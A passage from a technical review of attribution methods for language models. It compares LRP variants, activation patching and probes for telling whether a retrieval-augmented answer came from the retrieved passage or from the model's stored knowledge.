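
A defender of LRP could reply that leave-one-out is a poor standard because removing a word can create an input unlike anything the model saw in training. If the name "Tyson" is removed from a question, the model may react to the damaged wording as well as to the missing information. You and colleagues acknowledge that hiding tokens may have this effect. The objection also applies, probably more strongly, to the ordered removal tests that favour AttnLRP, because those tests remove many tokens at once.

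Leave-one-out also misses the effect of repeated information. Suppose a passage says twice that Tyson was a firefighter, and the logit of "firefighter" is 10 with either mention or both, but 4 with neither. Removing one mention leaves the logit at 10, so each mention gets a score of 0, although together they account for 6 units. A method that gave each mention 3 units would describe the passage's effect better but would disagree with leave-one-out.

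An input's importance can also be defined in several ways. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one input and keeping the rest. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs, which gives 8 to each number in the 2 · 3 · 4 example. In the IMDB experiment, leave-one-out scored 3.14 on ordered removal, about half the score of either form of LRP. Part of the reason may be that it scored single tokens while the test removed blocks. Even so, a method that does so much worse on another removal test can hardly be the only standard of faithfulness.

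None of these replies addresses the objection about implementation invariance. A defender could argue that LRP explains a particular computation, not just the function it computes. This is reasonable for internal components, since the intermediate product 2 · 3 exists in only one of the two programs. It is less convincing for inputs, because someone asking which words an answer depended on would not expect the explanation to change with the order of multiplication. You and colleagues suggested applying a single rule to a larger block of the attention computation, so that the grouping inside it no longer matters, but they did not develop such a rule.

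### Patching components

Activation patching intervenes inside the model without deleting any text. It runs the model on two similar prompts, replaces one component's activation in one run with its activation from the other, and measures the change in the output. The replacement comes from a real prompt, so it is less artificial than setting an activation to zero or deleting a word, but each component needs its own run.

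A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that component. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

RelP score = (activation on the other prompt − activation on the original prompt) · LRP coefficient

LRP multiplies a component's activation by a coefficient to get its relevance. RelP instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the component's activations on two prompts. RelP scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

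The test used sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Each was paired with a prompt that swapped the two people's roles. The table gives the method's correlations with activation patching over 100 such pairs, with those for attribution patching in brackets.

| | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
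|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.968 (0.753) | 0.962 (0.979) | 0.992 (0.195) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.853 (0.740) | 0.965 (0.461) | 0.956 (0.006) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.769 (0.391) | 0.956 (0.942) | 0.952 (0.910) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.549 (0.230) | 0.569 (0.395) | 0.622 (0.471) |

Across eight models and three types of component, RelP had a higher correlation than the gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons. The gain was largest for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 large, where the gradient was nearly useless. This is good evidence that LRP's rules for normalization and activation functions make the backward pass better at predicting the effects of real interventions.

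The results are less reassuring for work on retrieved context. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested and the only one close in size to those used in most retrieval experiments, had by far the lowest correlations. The task also requires only copying a name from the prompt, so it provides little evidence about components that supply stored facts. A closer test would pair a true passage with a counterfactual one.

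The RelP experiments don't settle the dispute between CP-LRP and AttnLRP either, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention. They note that the gains were smaller for attention outputs and that a better attention rule might improve them.

### Changing the weights inside attention

Layer-wise target propagation, also called Dual Path Attribution, is a more direct way to examine the attention rules. *Dual Path Attribution* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts with the vector that converts the model's final state into the logit of the chosen token, and passes it backward through the network so that every component has its own version. A component's score is the dot product of its output with its version of the vector, which measures how far the output points towards the chosen token.

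At each attention head, the method sends half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, as AttnLRP does. It also treats the softmax as AttnLRP does, so the scores don't add up exactly to the logit, as Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge. Their main comparisons include gradients, attention weights and other decompositions, but no form of LRP, so they don't show whether the method improves on LRP.

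They did, however, vary the proportions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sending all the relevance through the values treats attention much as CP-LRP does, while gated layers keep their equal split. Each score in the table is how quickly the correct answer's probability returns when the top-ranked tokens or components are restored, minus how much of it remains when they are removed. The last column uses the same type of sentence about giving as the RelP test.

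| Signal sent through the values | Tokens, film reviews | Components, giving sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78 | 54.07 |
| 20% | 26.74 | 60.52 |
| 50% (default) | 38.26 | 87.74 |
| 100% | 28.37 | 29.14 |

Sending everything through the values did clearly worse than the equal split on both tasks, the reverse of what You and colleagues found for BERT on SST. For a Llama model, this favours AttnLRP's choice. But the best proportions elsewhere in the network depended on the task. In the gated layers, sending 90% of the signal through the gate instead of 50% raised the component score from 87.74 to 153.37. For tokens in film reviews, the best gate share tested was 60%, which scored 38.88, hardly more than the default. Sending everything through the gate lowered that score to 32.42.

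### Moving credit from the passage to the question

Suppose that in the product of 2, 3 and 4, the 2 comes from the question and the 3 and 4 come from the retrieved passage. With the grouping (2 · 3) · 4, the passage receives 18 of the 24 units of relevance, or 75%. With 2 · (3 · 4), it receives 12 units, or 50%. Splitting the relevance equally among all three numbers at once gives the passage 67%. A detector with a threshold of 60% would classify the answer as grounded in the passage in the first and last cases but not with 2 · (3 · 4), although the function is the same in all three.

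The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP can have a similar effect. In the earlier single-head calculation, switching to AttnLRP lowered the passage's share from 100% to 56%, partly because the softmax's bias term absorbed some of the relevance.

That absorption can be large. In tests on image transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP kept 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP kept 0.82, although AttnLRP located objects better in one of the models. If as much relevance were lost in a language model, a passage's share of the logit would differ greatly from its share of the relevance that reached the tokens.

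None of these experiments compared a passage's share of the credit with a question's, so it remains uncertain how far credit moves in a real retrieval prompt. Jantsch and colleagues explained a model's prediction for one film review using four extreme settings of their weights, and the heatmaps highlighted different words. In contrast, when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the attention rule in part of a model that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, the gene rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. Rankings can stay similar even when shares change, but the choice of rule evidently matters much more in some models than in others.

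Token scores are more exposed to this problem than the lists of in-context and parametric heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues checked their ranking of heads by ablation, so their main result doesn't depend on AttnLRP being the right rule. A passage's share of relevance usually isn't checked this way. One could compute the share with both rules and trust a conclusion only if both support it, or remove the whole passage and measure how far the answer's logit falls. Removing the passage takes only one more forward pass and avoids the problem of repetition within it.

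## When the retrieved text repeats what the model already knows

A counterfactual passage contradicts the model's memory, so the answer shows which of the two the model used. But if the passage agrees with the model's memory, as when it correctly calls Tyson a boxer, the model could have produced the answer from either source, and we can't tell from the answer which one it used.

When the retrieved text and the model's memory agree, and either alone would have been enough to produce the answer, it is also unclear what it means to say that the model used one of them. Better labels would not solve this problem.

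### A capped output

Suppose a small network receives a context signal c and a memory signal m, adds them, and caps the result at 1:

output = min(c + m, 1)

Both signals are 1, so the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Three ways of scoring the signals give different results:

- Removal gives each signal a score of 0, because the output stays at 1 when either one drops to zero. It falls to 0 only if both do.
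- The gradient is also 0 for each signal, because the sum stays above 1 after any small change.
- LRP gives each signal 0.5. The cap has one input and one output, so the output's relevance of 1 passes through it unchanged. The epsilon rule (with ε at zero) then divides it in proportion to the two contributions.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used almost the same network to show that an important input can look irrelevant when its importance is measured by removing it or by taking gradients.

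The removal scores mean that neither signal is necessary while the other is present. LRP's 0.5 means that each signal supplied half of the sum before the cap, not that the output would fall by half without it. If the memory signal were 3, the LRP scores would be 0.75 for memory and 0.25 for context, although removing either signal would still not change the output. None of these scores identifies a single source that the network used, because it added both signals.

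LRP's result also depends on how the network is built. Shrikumar and colleagues made their cap from a rectifier, as 1 − max(0, 1 − c − m). This gives the same output for any signals of zero or more, but here the rectifier outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance. Other networks might give one source priority, as in c + (1 − c) · m, where memory counts only to the extent that the context signal falls short of 1.

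| Network, with both signals at 1 | Score from removing either signal | Gradient for either signal | LRP, context | LRP, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(c + m, 1), cap as one unit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − c − m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c + (1 − c) · m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| m + (1 − m) · c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two formulas both equal c + m − c · m, so those networks compute the same function but get opposite explanations. You et al. objected to AttnLRP on these grounds. Here, though, the difference is informative, because the memory term in the third network added nothing to the output. Removing the context signal can't reveal this, since the memory term then rises from 0 to 1 and makes up for the loss.

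In one respect, the toy case makes LRP look better than it would on a language model, because the toy's memory signal is an input with its own score and a language model's stored knowledge is not. The cap is more realistic than it looks, because normalization can have a similar effect in language models. Once one source has pushed a vector strongly towards "boxer", a second push in the same direction may change little.

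### What "used" could mean

Philosophers call a case like the first network overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In its example, Bob dies of poison that both Jane and Julie gave him. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not act. Memory is the backup in the third network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that interpretability research systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone, because it relies mostly on removing or replacing parts of a model.

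"The model used the passage" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that the answer would have been different without the passage, and by that test the model used neither the passage nor its memory. It can mean that the passage was enough to produce the answer, and by that test the model used both. It can also mean that the passage supplied some of the signal behind the answer. Whether it did depends on the computation inside the model, and the passage could count as used even though removing it would not change the answer.

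*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposed a graded definition, the degree of responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives it as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In the capped network, N is 1, so each signal's responsibility is 1/2. This matches LRP's answer only by coincidence. With a memory signal of 3, or in either of the last two networks in the table, responsibility stays at 1/2 while LRP's scores change.

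The right definition of an answer's source depends on the purpose. A company that corrects its documents needs to know how the model would answer if the passage were different. Editing the passage and asking again tests this more directly than any attribution for the original prompt. Someone studying how the model works may care more about which components contributed to the answer.

### Teaching the model the answer first

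Researchers usually can't know exactly what a model learned in training. To control what their models had learned, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open models (LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and kept the original models for comparison. Without context, fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

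Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 samples, each with a question and six passages. Three passages come from the fine-tuning texts and are labeled "in-weight". The other three come from a collection left out of fine-tuning and are labeled "in-context". GPT-4o helped select relevant passages, then rewrote all six as one continuous document with a marker where each began.

Trinh and colleagues proposed four metrics:

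- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) tests whether the top-ranked passages matter to the original model. It combines the share of the accuracy gain from context that those passages provide alone with the share that disappears when they are removed, by taking the square root of the product.
- Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks. Identical rankings score 1.
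- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of the first two.
- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages whose source a method labels correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

For the first metric, suppose accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with all six passages, 55% with only the top-ranked ones and 50% with only the rest. The top-ranked passages' share of the accuracy gain is then 0.75, the remaining passages' share is 0.5, and the score is 0.61.

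The four methods tested use perturbation, similarity or surrogate models, and LRP was not among them. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out for whole passages. TracLLM removes or isolates groups of passages and narrows the search step by step. ContextCite removes random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the effects. TokenShapley compares the hidden vectors of answer tokens with those of context tokens.

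| | CAC, LLaMA3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-32B | BCS, LLaMA3-8B | BCS, Qwen3-8B | BCS, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

(The BCS values are for the top three passages.)

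Ranking consistency was low, ranging from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest values are barely better than chance. TracLLM was usually best at finding passages that mattered to the original model, but its rankings were among the least consistent. No method had an APS above 0.48. After fine-tuning, the scores from the three removal-based methods generally fell, as expected from the capped network, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

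None of the methods could distinguish the sources. They produce only scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert the scores into source labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as in-context if it received at least a sixth of the total score, and as in-weight otherwise. SSP stayed close to 0.5 for every method and model, and the best result was 0.52. The choice of threshold does not explain this, because no threshold did noticeably better than chance on the two 8B models.

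These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage supporting the answer should keep its rank whether or not the model already knows the content. But if fine-tuning makes the model depend less on a passage, a method that measures dependence should reflect that change. The experiment also had no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so fine-tuning itself may account for some of the changes in rank.

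A more serious limitation is that the source labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. SSP covers only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, answered correctly without a passage. The fine-tuned model's weights could therefore have supplied every answer, and many "in-context" passages may have contributed nothing. Even a perfect measure of whether the model used a passage could score near 0.5 on these labels.

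### What carries over to relevance propagation

Here too, a passage might have a low relevance score either because it has nothing to do with the answer or because memory supplied most of the same signal. In the capped network, raising the memory signal from 0 to 1 lowers the context's relevance from 1 to 0.5, although the context signal is unchanged. A passage's relevance score should therefore change when a model learns what the passage says.

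LRP scores do not drop towards zero in the same way, because LRP divides up the logit the model actually produced. A passage can therefore keep a substantial share even when removing it would change nothing. This is an advantage when identifying what contributed to the output, but a drawback when the aim is to find out whether the passage made a difference.

No one has tested whether LRP would rank the six passages more consistently. If stored knowledge lowered every passage's relevance by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. But fine-tuning covered only three of the six passages, so the effect might be uneven. Source separation with LRP is also untested. Token relevance seems unlikely to do much better there, since it too gives each passage a single score and gives none to memory. Relevance for heads and feed-forward layers might do better. Trinh and colleagues' pairs of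 models would suit such a test because both models in a pair can receive the same prompt and differ only in what they have learned.

### Probes for the source

Another approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to recognize directly whether an answer came from the retrieved text or from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained their retrieval-head probe on counterfactual passages, as Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues had with an earlier probe in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024).

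Tighidet and colleagues asked a model to complete thousands of simple facts and recorded its answers, whether or not they were true. For each fact, they chose three replacement answers of the same type to which the model assigned very low probability. Each prompt stated the fact with one of these replacements and then repeated the query, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". They labelled the source as context if the model answered "Microsoft" and as memory if it repeated its original answer, "Amazon". They discarded all other completions.

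Tighidet and colleagues trained linear probes on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and tested the probes on kinds of facts left out of the training. The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that read only the first token, which comes before any conflict, stayed near 50%. The researchers acknowledged that their method does not cover cases where the retrieved text and the model's memory agree.

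*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) removes the conflict from the training data. Its dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and up to three names from each. The researchers prompted a model for each name without the passage, using three styles of prompt, and counted the name as known if any of them worked. For a known name, they deleted every mention from the passage, so the model had to recall it. For an unknown name, they left the mentions in place and deleted a different name, so the model had to read it from the passage. GPT-4o-mini then added an unfinished sentence that called for the name.

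This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each model. The main probe combines the vectors from all layers at the first token of the answer. The table gives accuracy for SQuAD and WebQuestions, and F1 averaged over the two sources for everything else.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, unseen articles | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| AttriWiki, best classifier that sees only the text | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
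| SQuAD, answer only in the passage | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| WebQuestions, no passage | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Tighidet and colleagues' conflicts | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |
| Same conflicts, Tighidet and colleagues' own probe | 0.640 | 0.745 | 0.757 |

The text-only classifiers did better than chance, so some of the labels can be predicted from the wording alone, but the probe did much better. It also beat the conflict-trained probe on conflict data. The SQuAD and WebQuestions results are weaker evidence for the probe, because every SQuAD answer in this test should count as contextual and every WebQuestions answer as parametric. A program that only checked whether a passage was present would classify all of them correctly.

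Brink and colleagues tested for that shortcut by pairing known facts with random passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as parametric. Accuracy fell to 72% when the random passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, so the probe partly responds to whether the answer appears in the text. However, they did not verify that those passages were irrelevant. Some evidence suggests that the probe also responds to whether the model uses the passage. When a question required memory and the passage was misleading, answers that the probe classified as contextual had an error rate up to about 70% higher.

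### When both sources are available

The definition of "parametric" limits what these probes can establish. Brink and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can produce it without the passage, a test they call an "operational proxy". The test works for building training data because they then remove one of the two sources. When both remain, the test shows only that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did. The passage itself may suppress recall. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), six models disregarded the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage was present, even if the passage was irrelevant.

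When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as contextual. Brink and colleagues conclude that models default to the passage. They may be right, but in the probe's training data, the passage contained the answer in every contextual example and in no parametric one. The result could therefore mean that the model used the passage, or only that the passage contained the answer.

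A different internal measure gives the opposite result. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, instructed models to follow only the context or only their own knowledge, and learned one direction in the hidden vectors for each instruction. They then measured how far the vector for an answer extended along each direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it extended further along the memory direction in "supportive" cases, where both sources lead to the same answer, and further along the context direction when the sources conflicted.

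The directions do affect behaviour, since in 83% to 96% of cases changing a vector along them produced the answer that the matching instruction would have given. But the supportive cases came mostly from datasets of common-sense questions, and the conflicts from datasets of edited facts, so the type of question could explain some of the difference. Brink and colleagues tested the base version of the same Llama model on different questions, which may also matter. The agreeing cases have no independent label that could show which measure is right.

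One could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, did this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Asked for the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" after a document that said so and after one about the capital of Canada. They attributed the first answer to the document and the second to their own knowledge. (The experiments kept only runs that followed this pattern, which was over 90% of them in most conditions.)

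When Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced the stored vectors for the document after the model had answered, the reported source never changed, so the models were not producing it by checking the document again. They then copied the stored vectors for the question and answer from one run to another, where both runs had answered "Paris". This changed the reported source in every case, although the words and the document stayed the same.

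Two runs with the same answer can therefore leave different internal traces, which is encouraging for any method that looks inside the model. But the traces might show only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The prompts instructed the models to use any relevant document, so they normally used one when it was available, and Afendulev and colleagues state that their experiments do not separate availability from use.

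In the two smaller models, they also gave the model documents that contradicted its knowledge and shifted the stored vectors while it was still answering. This switched 51% to 71% of answers from the document's version to the remembered one, and 73% to 85% in the other direction. The trace is therefore connected to which source the model chooses when the two conflict. When the sources agree, the same intervention can't show which one the model chose, because the answer would be "Paris" either way.
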